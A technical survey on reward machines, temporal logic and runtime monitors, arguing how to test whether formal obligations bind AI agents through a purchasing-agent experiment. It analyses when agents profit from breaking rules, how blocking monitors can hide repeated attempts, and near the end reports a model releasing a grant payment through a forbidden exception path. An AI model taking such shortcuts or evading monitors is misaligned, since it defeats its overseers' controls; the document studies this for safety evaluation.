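# What a convincing realistic-scale test of formal obligations for AI agents would require

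## Reward machines, temporal logic and labeling functions

Reward machines and temporal-logic formulas are two formal ways to state what an AI agent must do and must avoid over the course of a task. Either can serve as a specification, a statement exact enough for a computer to check the agent's behavior against it step by step. A specification usually contains several obligations, which are single requirements such as "never pay before approval". In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for reasoning about programs. Reward machines date from 2018 and come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

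Most experiments with these tools use small grid maps, where a program can detect without error what has just happened. An agent that handles invoices, web pages and camera images is a harder case. It is still open whether a formal specification would bind such an agent, meaning that the agent would comply because of the specification even when a violation would be advantageous. Designing or judging an experiment on that question requires some technical concepts, nearly all of which can be illustrated with a single toy office example.

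### Rewards that depend on the past

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent in state s chooses an action a and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. It then receives a numerical reward r(s, a, s′). The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Textbooks call this setup a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, neither the next state nor the reward depends on how the agent reached the current state.

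Many ordinary tasks break that condition. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a grid-based office environment with coffee machines, a mail room, a delivery office, and decorations that break when the agent steps on them. In the coffee task, the agent gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and then reaching the office. An agent that enters the office gets the reward only if it visited a coffee machine earlier, but its position on the grid is the same whether or not it did.

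A programmer could fix this by manually adding a "has coffee" flag to the state, which works for one errand. A dozen obligations with their own orderings and exceptions would need a dozen improvised flags, and it would be hard to check that the flags together implement the intended rule. Reward machines make the same fix in a uniform and inspectable way.

### Propositions, labels and traces

The raw material is a set P of propositions, yes-or-no statements about the current step. In the office world there are eight: the agent is at a coffee machine, at the mail room, at the office, on a decoration, or at one of four marked spots, A to D. A labeling function decides which of them hold. Formally it is a map

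L : S × A × S → 2^P

which takes a transition (old state, action, new state) and returns a set of propositions, namely those that are true after that transition. Everything outside the set counts as false. The sequence of sets that a run produces is its trace.

A specification is evaluated only on the trace, so the choice of P limits what it can require. If P contains no proposition for decorations, no formula or machine over P can forbid the agent from stepping on them. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition that labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward.

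On a grid, the labeling function looks up squares in a table, but an agent built on a language model needs a much more complex function. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines it over the whole history of inputs and outputs, because a single message may give only a partial view of, for example, whether the agent has greeted the customer. A classifier, a unit test, a human rater or another language model can serve as the labeling function, though any of them can be wrong.

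### The coffee task by hand

A reward machine consists of a finite set U of states, an initial state u₀, some terminal states, a transition function and a reward function. In the simple version, which is enough here, both functions take the machine's current state and the current label; one returns the next machine state and the other returns a number. The coffee task needs four states:

- u₀, no coffee yet. A decoration leads to the failed state with reward 0. Coffee leads to u₁ with reward 0. Any other label leaves the machine in u₀.
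- u₁, coffee in hand. A decoration leads to the failed state with reward 0. The office leads to the done state with reward 1. Any other label leaves the machine in u₁.
- Done and failed, both terminal. The episode ends there.

Parac and colleagues work through a short run on a 12 by 9 version of the map. The agent starts at square (4, 6), one step to the right of a coffee machine and two steps above the office.

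| Move | Square | Label | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | (4, 6) | { } | u₀ | 0 |
| left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4, 6) | { } | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 5) | { } | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4, 4) | {office} | done | 1 |

The agent stands on square (4, 6) twice. The first time it should go left, for the coffee; the second time it should go down, to the office. A policy that assigns one fixed action to each square cannot do both, but a policy that bases its action on the pair (square, machine state) can, because ((4, 6), u₀) and ((4, 6), u₁) are different pairs. With γ = 0.9, the first pair has a value of 0.9³ = 0.729, since the reward is four moves away, and the second has a value of 0.9, since the reward is two moves away.

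The rewards behave the same way. A step from (4, 5) down into the office earns a reward of 0 if the machine is in u₀ and 1 if it is in u₁, and nothing else about the past matters. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, in general, the environment and the machine together form an ordinary Markov decision process, in which each state is a pair of an environment state and a machine state. Here, 108 squares and four machine states give 432 pairs, and any standard learning algorithm applies.

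Because the learner can inspect the machine, it can also learn more from each step. Suppose the agent enters the office without coffee and earns nothing. The learner can see from the machine's definition that the same move in u₁ would have earned 1, so it can add that imagined experience to its data. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this technique counterfactual experiences for reward machines.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can distinguish only the histories that regular expressions can distinguish. It can express "at most three refunds" because a few states are enough to count to three. But "never more refunds than sales" requires an unbounded count when runs can be any length, so no reward machine can express it. In their course slides, *Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan list extensions that add a stack or counters for such cases.

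### Obligations as formulas

Drawing a machine state by state is tedious once the rules multiply, and many people would rather write rules than diagrams. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds a few operators on time to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). At a given step of a trace:

- ○φ ("next φ") holds if φ holds at the following step.
- φ until ψ holds if ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.
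- ◇φ ("eventually φ") holds if φ holds now or at some later step.
- □φ ("always φ") holds if φ holds now and at every later step.

Many papers write the four temporal operators as X, U, F and G. The coffee task becomes □¬decoration ∧ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office), which means that the agent never reaches a decoration, and at some point gets coffee and then reaches the office.

Three patterns cover much of what people want from an agent. The simplest is a prohibition, such as □¬decoration. The second is "whenever A, eventually B". Alamdari and colleagues give the example that a valid invoice must eventually be paid, written □(invoice → ◇paid). If two invoices arrive and the agent then makes only one payment, that payment makes ◇paid true for both. The third pattern ties each payment to its own invoice, which requires variables as well as propositions. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a specification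 language for agents that call software tools, allows formulas of the form "for every x", where x ranges over the files, arguments or records in the trace.

The remaining pattern is "not A until B". For example, the rule that nothing ships before payment is confirmed can be written as ¬ship until paid. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) point out in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that LTL's "until" is strong, which means that B must eventually happen. If the customer never pays and the agent correctly never ships, the run violates the formula. A designer who wants only the ordering can instead write (¬ship until paid) ∨ □¬ship.

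Alechina and Logan describe how to turn a formula in LTLf, the variant of LTL for finite traces, into a reward machine. Software translates the formula into a finite automaton, and the designer assigns a reward of, for example, 1 to entering an accepting terminal state, minus infinity to entering a rejecting one, and 0 otherwise. In the worst case, the automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. They state that any optimal policy for the resulting machine satisfies the formula, provided that some policy can. This guarantee covers only optimal policies. Simple table-based learning converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that deep Q-networks, a standard method that replaces the table with a neural network, have no such guarantee. Compliance therefore has to be measured in larger agents.

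### What a finite run can settle

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but every experiment ends after finitely many steps. How much this matters depends on the obligation. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions of safety and liveness that the field still uses. A safety property forbids some "bad thing", and any run that violates it reaches a step after which no continuation can satisfy the property. A liveness property requires some "good thing", and every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property.

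The pattern "whenever A, eventually B" is the difficult one because no finite record, however long, determines whether it holds. Amjad and colleagues use the equivalent rule that every request eventually receives an acknowledgment. Any finite record could be followed by endless unanswered requests, which would make the rule false, or by endless acknowledgments, which would make it true. Runtime monitoring therefore uses three verdicts (violated, satisfied, undecided), and for this rule the verdict is always undecided.

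| Obligation | Formula | Can a finite run break it? | Can a finite run fulfil it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never step on a decoration | □¬decoration | yes | no |
| Fetch coffee at some point | ◇coffee | no | yes |
| Pay after every invoice | □(invoice → ◇paid) | no | no |
| No shipping until payment | ¬ship until paid | yes | yes |

The last row mixes safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider split "until" into a safety part (no shipping before payment) and a liveness part (payment happens), and they prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. This is useful to experimenters because a finite log can prove violations only of an obligation's safety part.

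LTLf treats a trace as complete, so an invoice still unpaid at the end counts as a violation. Amjad and colleagues object that this reading fits completed runs, whereas a monitor typically sees the beginning of a run that continues. If the task really ends at step 500, an unpaid invoice is a violation. If the experimenter merely stopped recording then, the outcome is still undetermined, and scoring it as a violation would be unfair to the agent.

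### Reward, monitor, blocking monitor

Elkoussy and Perez use the same specification for three different jobs, which makes the differences between the jobs easy to see.

A specification used as a training reward shapes the policy. Elkoussy and Perez give each constraint a weight and score a finished trace as 1 minus the violated share of the total weight, so partial compliance earns partial credit. This helps learning, but it also gives each violation a limited penalty that other parts of the reward can offset. Their training reward gives half its weight to the compliance score, a quarter to the correctness of the answer and a quarter to closeness to a model trace. Breaking a constraint that carries a tenth of the compliance weight directly lowers the reward by 0.05, while a right answer can add more than 0.2. In their benchmark the correct procedure leads to the correct answer, so compliance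 and correctness do not conflict. If they did, this reward could favor the violation.

A monitor leaves the policy unchanged. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes it as observing the run step by step and raising an alarm once the behavior so far violates the specification. Alamdari and colleagues build their monitor by rewriting the formula after each step into whatever the rest of the run must still satisfy. For example, a step with an invoice and no payment turns □(invoice → ◇paid) into ◇paid ∧ □(invoice → ◇paid), which adds a required payment to the original rule. A later payment restores the original formula. For ¬ship until paid, a step with neither event changes nothing, a payment turns the formula into "true", and a shipment without payment turns it into "false", which raises the alarm. Alamdari and colleagues prove that these verdicts are correct given a perfect labeling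 function. They also offer a variant that resets after each violation, because the basic monitor stays at "false" and cannot count a second one.

A blocking monitor checks each action before it is executed. Elkoussy and Perez's system appends the proposed tool call to the trace so far and executes the call only if the extended trace does not definitively violate any enforceable constraint. This works for the safety part of a specification, but it cannot make an agent pay an invoice, because no single call breaks an "eventually" rule. Elkoussy and Perez therefore score such rules after the run. When a monitor blocks violations, a clean record of executed actions no longer shows that the agent attempted none. An agent that tries to ship unpaid goods at every step leaves the same list of executed actions as one that never tries, and only the log of blocked calls distinguishes them.

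In Elkoussy and Perez's milder setting, block-and-warn, the program stops a violating call and returns a warning, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it exactly. Their stricter setting, soft-block, ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

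## What the grid-world and crafting experiments show and what they leave untested

Research on reward machines has relied heavily on three small simulated worlds: the office grid, a crafting grid modeled on the video game Minecraft, and a box of moving colored balls known as the water world. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) used all three when they introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. The experiments give good evidence that agents learn faster when they can see the structure of their reward, but little evidence about whether a formal rule would restrain an agent that stood to gain by breaking it, because an agent in these worlds almost never gains by breaking a rule.

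### The three standard worlds

The office world is the 12 by 9 grid from the coffee example, where the agent's position determines all eight propositions. In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues list four tasks: deliver coffee to the office, deliver the mail, visit the marked spots A to D, and deliver both coffee and mail. All four forbid breaking a decoration. The learning problem is tiny. The coffee task has 432 pairs of square and machine state and four possible moves, so there are at most 1,728 values to learn. Training ran for 50,000 steps.

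The crafting maps contain wood, grass and iron, along with places to use them, such as a toolshed, a workbench and a factory. The shortest of the ten tasks take two events (for a plank, get wood and then use the toolshed), and the longest takes five (for a gem, get wood, use the workbench, get iron, use the toolshed, and use the axe). Where the order of two steps does not matter, the machine accepts either, so an agent building a bridge can get the iron or the wood first. None of the tasks forbids anything, so any other event may happen between the required ones. Training ran for a million steps on ten randomly generated maps, with three runs per map. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives the size of the maps.

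The water world replaces squares with continuous positions. Balls drift at constant speed and bounce off the walls, and the agent, itself a ball, steers by changing its velocity. It receives the positions and velocities as numbers, not as an image. The propositions record which color of ball it has just touched. Eight of the ten tasks require touches in some order and ignore any extra ones. The other two require a strict sequence, such as red, then green, then blue, and the agent fails if it touches any other color on the way. Training ran for two million steps.

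### What the scores measure

Toro Icarte and colleagues paused training at regular intervals to test the agent on every task, and reported its average discounted reward as a fraction of the highest achievable value. They compared several methods with a learner that keeps separate values for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. On the office tasks, this learner quickly reached the optimum. Ordinary Q-learning, which updates only the values for its current situation, had not found an optimal policy after 50,000 steps. Hierarchical methods, which learn to reach each landmark as fast as possible and then chain those skills together, settled on worse routes. They optimize each leg separately, so they cannot take into account that the nearest coffee machine may be in the wrong direction for the office.

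This is a sound result about learning speed, but the same score can be badly misleading as a measure of compliance. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that an agent receives a reward of 1 for a delivery. A slow agent that always takes seven more steps than necessary and never breaks a decoration scores 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. A careless agent that takes the best permitted route in half of its runs and breaks a decoration in the other half scores higher, at 0.50. An agent that delivers perfectly half of the time and otherwise wanders until time runs out also scores 0.50, although it breaks nothing. Measuring compliance therefore requires counting broken decorations directly.

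### What the decoration rule costs the agent

The decoration rule is the nearest thing to an obligation in the office world, but the agent never has to choose between the rule and the reward. Breaking a decoration makes the delivery worthless, so an agent that only maximizes reward will avoid decorations even when the safe route is longer. If the safe route takes four more steps, the detour reduces the discounted value of the delivery by about a third, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, but the shortcut earns nothing. A simple test of whether the rule binds the agent would need a shortcut that still earned something.

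The machine also gives a violation the same reward as doing nothing. This becomes visible with reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. In their later journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate these additions for the coffee task with γ = 0.9. An agent that already has the coffee gets 0.1 for each step on which nothing happens, and 1.0 for breaking a decoration. They acknowledge that the second reward is undesirable, and explain that the theory behind this kind of shaping requires all terminal states to have the same potential, so the designer cannot give the bad ones a lower potential.

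Idling forever is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.0, the same as breaking a decoration at once. Shaping has preserved the original ranking, in which a successful delivery comes first and all other outcomes tie for last. That ranking suits a designer who only wants coffee, but one who would rather have no coffee than a broken decoration needs a machine that ranks breaking a decoration below failing to deliver coffee, for example by giving it a negative reward.

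The strict tasks in the water world have the same structure, because the agent fails the task if it touches the wrong thing. So does a variant of the crafting maps that adds a clock and a shelter. Each move takes an hour, and the agent has to be in the shelter from nine in the evening until five in the morning. Waiting there can take eight moves, which substantially reduces a discounted reward. But being outside during those hours makes the formula false and the reward zero, so the agent again has nothing to gain from a violation.

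### The same worlds in 2026

Researchers have since changed the learning methods much more than the test worlds. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses a modified office world, in a discrete and a continuous version, as its running example. The example task rewards progress through three sub-tasks in a fixed order, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The task as described contains no prohibition.

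*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) drops one convenient assumption by making its agent learn from raw observations which propositions hold. The experiments still use a Minecraft-like grid and a continuous navigation task, and they test whether training converges and whether the agent can follow formulas it has not seen before.

The most recent example is the journal paper by Parac and colleagues, published in October 2026, on learning reward machines when the sensors make mistakes. They use three tasks in the office world and three in the water world, which has twelve balls in six colors. They measure performance by the undiscounted return per episode, which is the total reward in one attempt at the task. They mention CALVIN, a benchmark for robot arms that follow instructions in ordinary language, as a direction for future work.

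Familiar tasks suit the purposes of those papers, because anyone who proposes a better way to learn a reward machine needs to compare it with older methods. The problem is treating a long list of successes on such tasks as evidence that the specifications would control a more capable agent.

### Partial steps up

Some experiments do go further, in the agent's senses, in the variety of its instructions or in the complexity of its surroundings.

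In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained agents that receive an LTL formula as part of their input and can follow formulas absent from their training. They used two test beds, a grid and a simulated robot that moves continuously and uses lidar (distance sensing) to navigate among colored zones. The instructions come from two families. The more than 10³⁹ partially ordered tasks require several sequences of events and leave some of the ordering to the agent. The more than 970 million avoidance tasks specify goals and what the agent must avoid on the way to them.

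These numbers count possible instructions. The agent follows one instruction at a time, so it was never under 970 million obligations, or even a dozen. The avoidance tasks do contain genuine prohibitions, and a robot may have to take a longer route to respect them. But the training reward comes from satisfying the formula, and no separate objective rewards the robot for crossing a forbidden zone. The specification is an input, which is useful for later experiments because an experimenter can add or remove a prohibition and run the same trained agent again. An agent trained on one fixed machine would have to learn from scratch.

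In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the work of writing the machines. They gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, a task description and a picture of the environment, and it produced the reward machine, the code for the labeling function, and a short English instruction for each machine state. A second model criticized the draft over several rounds, and a person could approve or correct the result. A separate learning agent then trained on the finished machine, and its input included the current instruction, converted into a vector of numbers. Similar instructions have similar vectors, so the agent can reuse what it learned about picking up a red key when a new machine includes an instruction about a blue one.

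The environments were more demanding than the office and included grid puzzles with nested locked doors, a three-dimensional world in which the agent must gather wood, stone and iron before mining a diamond, and simulated robot arms. On three of the hardest grid puzzles, the agent with the generated machine earned close to the maximum reward, while the comparison agents made no progress. In the diamond task, the agent with the machine consistently completed the whole sequence, while an agent rewarded only for the diamond hardly got started. It also succeeded more often than an agent with only the sparse reward on most of the robot-arm tasks.

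The machines in these experiments describe goals to be completed in stages, because their purpose is to aid training. Creus Castanver and colleagues add the machine's reward to the environment's own reward, and they state that a well-designed machine leaves the optimal policy of the original task unchanged. That guarantee is desirable in a training aid, but an obligation that requires the agent to give up reward has to change the optimal policy. If the highest-reward way to get a diamond involves breaking a rule, a machine that preserves the optimal policy also preserves the violation.

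Camacho and colleagues also applied reward machines to vision-based robot manipulation in 2021. In their journal paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues use a simulated cheetah-like runner with six joints, whose controller chooses how much force to apply to each. In one task, the agent has 1,000 steps and receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap it completes between two points. The best method averaged nine laps by the end of training. In the other, the agent receives 1,000 for reaching a distant point. Both tasks also impose a small penalty for using large forces.

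Unlike the rule about decorations, the force penalty conflicts with the goal, because running faster takes more force but earns more laps. However, as with Elkoussy and Perez's weighted constraints, other reward can offset the penalty, so the agent may violate the requirement any number of times if it accepts the penalty each time. An obligation such as "never pay before approval" is supposed to hold even when breaking it would be worth a great deal.

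### What remains untested

Most of these experiments rely on labels that are correct by construction. *ARM-FM* is a partial exception, because a language model writes the labeling code and can get it wrong. Creus Castanver and colleagues tested this by having several open models generate machines and code for 1,000 grid tasks and having another language model judge whether the results were correct. Larger models did better, and one model was noticeably better at writing valid machines than at writing the code that detects events. Such a judge can make the same mistakes as the models it grades. The goals also have an independent check, because the environment rewards the agent for the diamond whatever the labeling code detects. A prohibition would have no such check unless the experimenter built one.

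The specifications are also small. The three office machines that Toro Icarte and colleagues use as examples have four, four and five states, and no office task imposes more than one prohibition. Multitask training does not change this, because the agent works on one task per episode. The standard task lists contain no tasks in which several obligations apply at once and meeting one can make it harder to meet another. An agent in a company might be subject to a spending limit, an approval rule and a deadline on the same afternoon.

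Episodes are short too. Parac and colleagues cap them at 500 or 1,000 steps in the office and at 150 in the water world, and a successful run ends much earlier. If an agent broke a rule once in 10,000 steps on average, and a typical delivery took 20 steps, a violation would appear in about one delivery in 500. A learning curve could easily hide that, but an agent that worked continuously would soon break the rule. Longer tasks may also pose different kinds of difficulty. In Parac and colleagues' experiments, performance with 80% accurate sensors dropped sharply when the sequence reached five locations.

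No one in these experiments tries to fool the labeling function. Any label errors come from random noise or from imperfect classifiers and code, and are as likely to hurt the agent as to help it. A supplier who wants an early payment, or an agent that earns more when a check fails, would look for errors that benefit them. Good performance under random noise is therefore weak evidence about performance under attack.

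Finally, the published results report success, as reward, return, laps completed or the share of tasks solved. The calculation with the slow and careless agents shows how much these measures can miss. This gap is the easiest to close; in the office world, for example, counting violations would take one extra line of code.

### Why small test beds are still worth using

Researchers have good reasons to keep using the office world, the most important being that the best possible result is known. Toro Icarte and colleagues computed the optimal policy for the office tasks exactly, using value iteration, a standard method that works backward from the rewards when the rules of the environment are known. A score of 1 therefore means that the agent cannot do better, and a score of 0.9 means that the learning method fell short of the optimum. In the water world they had no known optimum, so they normalized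 scores by the best run of any method they tried. A score of 1 there means only that no other method they tried did better.

An exact optimum would be just as useful for studying obligations. A researcher could compute the best policy with the rule and the best policy without it, and the difference in reward would be exactly how much an agent gives up by complying. No one can compute this for an agent that reads email and negotiates with suppliers. The experimenter has to use other agents' behavior to estimate how much the agent could gain by breaking the rule, and an agent that seems obedient may simply not have noticed the profitable violation.

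Experiments in small worlds also take little computation. An office run takes seconds on a single processor core, so Toro Icarte and colleagues could repeat the experiment 60 times and report the spread of the results. They used 20 runs for the running cheetah. When they trained the standard learning method for longer on the lap task, it ran for 30 million steps and more than three days without finding a policy better than random. Creus Castanver and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds. Three runs may be enough to show that one method solves a task and another never does, but they give little evidence about a violation that happens in one run out of fifty.

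The other advantage is that the experimenter can change one thing at a time. Parac and colleagues lowered a sensor's accuracy from 100% to 90% and then to 80% while keeping the tasks and the range of maps the same, so they could attribute the change in performance to the sensor. Toro Icarte and colleagues used the same simulated cheetah body in two tasks and changed only the reward machine. They found that the method that performed best at running laps was unreliable at reaching a distant point. In a test with a web browser, a language model and a changing set of documents, a failure can have many causes, and it may be impossible to reproduce the one that mattered.

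Several of the gaps have nothing to do with size, so a small world is a sensible place to start testing them. On the same 108 squares, a researcher could let the office agent keep part of its reward after breaking a decoration, add a second rule that conflicts with the first, allow an opponent to falsify a few labels, and count every violation. If the rule failed to constrain the agent even there, with exact labels and a known optimum, there would be little reason to expect better from a purchasing system. Success would be less informative, because the agent would have faced only the shortcuts the designer put on the map. A capable agent in a rich environment can find shortcuts the designer never thought of, so a larger test is needed to see what it does with them.

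The table sets the main test beds against these gaps. Nobody attacked the labels in any of them.

| Test bed | Source of the labels | What the specification required | Length | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office world | The agent's square | Reach places; break no decorations | At most 500 or 1,000 steps in the 2026 version | Reward or return |
| Crafting maps | Events in the simulator | Gather and use materials; the ten original tasks forbid nothing | Two to five events | Reward |
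| Water world | Contact with colored balls | Touch colors in order; two of ten tasks forbid other colors | At most 150 steps in the 2026 version | Reward or return |
| Colored zones | The simulator | Reach zones; some instructions also forbid zones | One instruction per episode | Return |
| *ARM-FM* environments | Code written by a language model | Finish a series of sub-goals | Four materials in the diamond task | Reward and success rate |
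| Simulated cheetah | The runner's position | Run laps or reach a point, with a small price on force | 1,000 steps in the lap task | Reward and laps |

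## Stating the claim and choosing the comparison

An experiment in which an agent breaks few rules can support four different claims, which are easy to confuse:

1. The specification speeds up learning.
2. The agent complies with the specification.
3. The agent complies although a violation would pay.
4. The agent complies because of the specification.

Only the last two concern binding, and an experiment on binding must establish both. "Pay" here refers to the dominant goal, the objective that earns most of the agent's reward, before subtracting any penalty for the violation.

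Toro Icarte and colleagues claimed that reward machines lead to faster learning and better final policies. That claim could be true however often the agent violated its obligations. Compliance alone is weak evidence because an agent may comply only because it has no opportunity to do otherwise or cannot work the payment software. Compliance under temptation rules out those explanations, but a language model may have learned from its training text that companies do not pay unapproved invoices, and it might behave just as well without the specification. Conversely, an agent may follow a specification faithfully until something valuable is at stake.

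It helps to write the claim down in advance. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, do this for ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated work assignments in which a performance target conflicts with rules in plain language. They state that the benchmark supports comparisons between models, between versions of a model and between two wordings of the target, but not estimates of how often incidents happen in real use or causal claims about training methods. The claim that a particular specification binds a particular agent is also causal, so the experimenter has to vary the specification to test it.

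### The purchasing agent

A constructed example makes the choices concrete. A purchasing agent buys supplies for a simulated company over 60 simulated days. It reads e-mails and scanned invoices, places orders and makes payments through software tools, and earns reward for savings. It has four obligations:

1. Never pay an invoice before approval.
2. Pay every valid invoice within 30 days.
3. Place no order with a flagged supplier until the company has cleared that supplier.
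4. Report any wrongful payment within one day.

For each obligation, the test needs a situation in which the agent gains by breaking it. For example, a supplier might offer a discount for payment today while the manager who approves invoices is away until Monday. If the savings score counts only money that has left the account, the agent can raise its score by leaving an invoice overdue. The flagged supplier might also be the cheapest. If a wrongful payment lowers the score only once someone reports it, the agent scores higher by not reporting it.

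### When a violation pays

Suppose a violation raises the expected reward from the dominant goal by G, and each labeled violation incurs a penalty F. Let d be the probability that the working labels (the labeling function's outputs that the reward depends on) register the violation. The violation then changes the agent's expected reward by G − dF, so a reward-maximizing agent violates the obligation when G > dF, or equivalently when d < G/F.

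Suppose the purchasing agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its savings target and 0 otherwise. Honest purchasing reaches the target with probability 0.6, and paying before approval raises that to 0.9, so G = 0.3. With a penalty of 1, the agent pays before approval whenever the chance of detection is below 0.3.

| Detection chance | Reward for complying | Reward for violating | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
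| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | violate |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | indifferent |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 | comply |

The specification is the same in every row, so any claim that it binds the agent is about the specification together with a particular labeling function. At a detection chance of 0.2, the agent takes the shortcut in every run, but the working labels show a violation in only a fifth of them. An experimenter therefore needs reference labels, an independent record of what happened that is used only for scoring and never shown to the agent.

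Whether the agent violates the specification depends on the value of the goal as well as on the detector. If reaching the target were worth V instead of 1, the gain from a violation would be 0.3V, and even at a detection chance of 0.9 the agent would violate once V exceeded 3. A test at a single value shows at most that the specification holds for goals worth no more than that, so the experimenter should increase the value in steps and report where the agent stops complying.

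A larger penalty can deter violations, but false alarms can make it deter honest work too. At a detection chance of 0.2 and with no false alarms, any penalty above 1.5 is enough to make honesty the better choice. If the labels also report a violation in a fraction f of honest runs, honesty earns 0.6 − fF, and violating earns more than honesty when 0.3 > (d − f)F. With d = 0.2, f = 0.1 and a penalty of 10, violating earns −1.1 and honesty −0.4, but buying nothing earns 0, so the best policy is to stop working. The reward of minus infinity in Alechina and Logan's construction has the same problem, since any chance of a false alarm makes honest purchasing as bad as theft.

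Deterrence weakens further when penalties arrive long after the violation. The formula gives a prediction that needs testing, because a trained neural network is not guaranteed to maximize its reward, and real agents may depart from the calculation in either direction.

### Constraints and blocking

A designer can also avoid putting savings and violations on the same scale. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) keeps the agent's mission separate from its normative constraints. It cites results showing that a memoryless (Markovian) reward cannot in general guarantee that a reward-maximizing policy satisfies an LTL formula. Reward machines avoid part of this problem, but if the penalty is finite, a large enough saving can still outweigh it.

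*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an architecture by Neufeld that learns two values for each action, the expected reward and the expected number of violations. The agent first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the most rewarding of those. For the purchasing agent, the shortcut carries 0.2 expected labeled violations and honest purchasing carries none, so the agent stays honest however much the target is worth. This depends on the labels, though. If the labeling function never registered early payments, both routes would have zero expected violations and the agent would take the shortcut.

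Constrained optimization often uses a softer rule that maximizes reward subject to a limit c on the average number of labeled violations per run. If the shortcut leads to at most one violation per run, the agent can take it in a fraction c/d of runs, where d is the chance that a violation is detected. With c at 0.1, that is half of all runs if d is 0.2, but one run in nine if d is 0.9. A paper that reports "at most 0.1 violations per run" from the working labels could describe either case.

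A blocking monitor makes a violation less likely to succeed but does not penalize the attempt. If the monitor stops every labeled violation and the agent can then return to honest purchasing without penalty, one attempt at the shortcut is worth 0.9(1 − d) + 0.6d, where d is the chance of detection. This exceeds the 0.6 from honest purchasing for every d below 1. When d is 0.9, the attempt is worth 0.63, so a reward-maximizing agent tries in every run and succeeds in a tenth of them. If it could try ten times per run and the monitor's errors were independent, it would succeed in about 65% of runs. If the run instead ends at the first blocked call, the attempt is worth only 0.9(1 − d), and the agent stops trying once d exceeds one third.

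Blocking violations can therefore produce an excellent compliance record even when the agent keeps attempting them. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates temporal rules into first-order logic and enforces them as the model generates its output. The paper reports 100% conformance on several benchmarks. This is strong evidence that the combined system complies, which may be all a company needs, but it does not show that the agent itself is bound by the rules.

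### Five versions of the experiment

The purchasing experiment needs at least five arms, with the same e-mails, prices and temptations in each.

| Arm | What the agent receives | What the arm is for |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | The savings goal only | Shows whether the agent can find the shortcuts and wants them |
| Rules in plain language | The four obligations as sentences in its instructions | Shows how much a formal specification has to improve on |
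| Flat penalty | The same sentences, and a fixed deduction for each labeled violation | Separates the effect of punishment from that of formal structure |
| Specification as reward | The same sentences, with rewards from a reward machine whose state the agent can see | Tests whether the formal structure adds anything |
| Blocking monitor | The same sentences, and a program that stops labeled violations | Tests prevention; attempts and executed violations need separate counts |

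If the experimenter trains the agent in the penalty and reward-machine arms, the other arms need the same amount of training on savings alone, because extra practice could otherwise explain the difference. The penalty and reward-machine arms should also share one labeling function and the same total penalty for a given violation. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) considers punishments of different magnitudes for different situations. This may well be sensible, but comparing graded punishments with flat ones mixes the effect of size with the effect of structure.

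*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) is a precedent for the reward-machine arm. It describes a learning agent that perceives one set of features of the world, while an authority states temporal-logic restrictions over another set. The agent learns to conform "as much as possible". A purchasing agent that reads e-mails while the company's auditors read the ledger is in the same position. That standard of conformity is too weak for a claim about binding, so the experimenter has to state how much non-conformity would count as failure.

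A test can easily make the plain-language arm unfairly weak. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) placed 12 open models in seven simulated organizations and gave them 97 kinds of assignment that they could complete only by breaking a rule. The rule appeared either in the user's instruction or in an internal document that the agent had to open. On average, the models violated 4.7% of the rules when the user stated them and 32.2% when the same rules were in documents. In the category closest to the purchasing agent, which includes payments without approval, the figures were 0.9% and 27.7%.

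Ignorance of the rule explains very little of this gap. In a condition that also pressed the agents to finish, 98.3% of the document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared on the agent's screen. In one case, Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. The software had an exception path meant only for payments that the bank had returned. The model wrote down that restriction, then released the money through the exception path anyway. When the user stated the rule, the model kept refusing through six prompts that urged it to continue.

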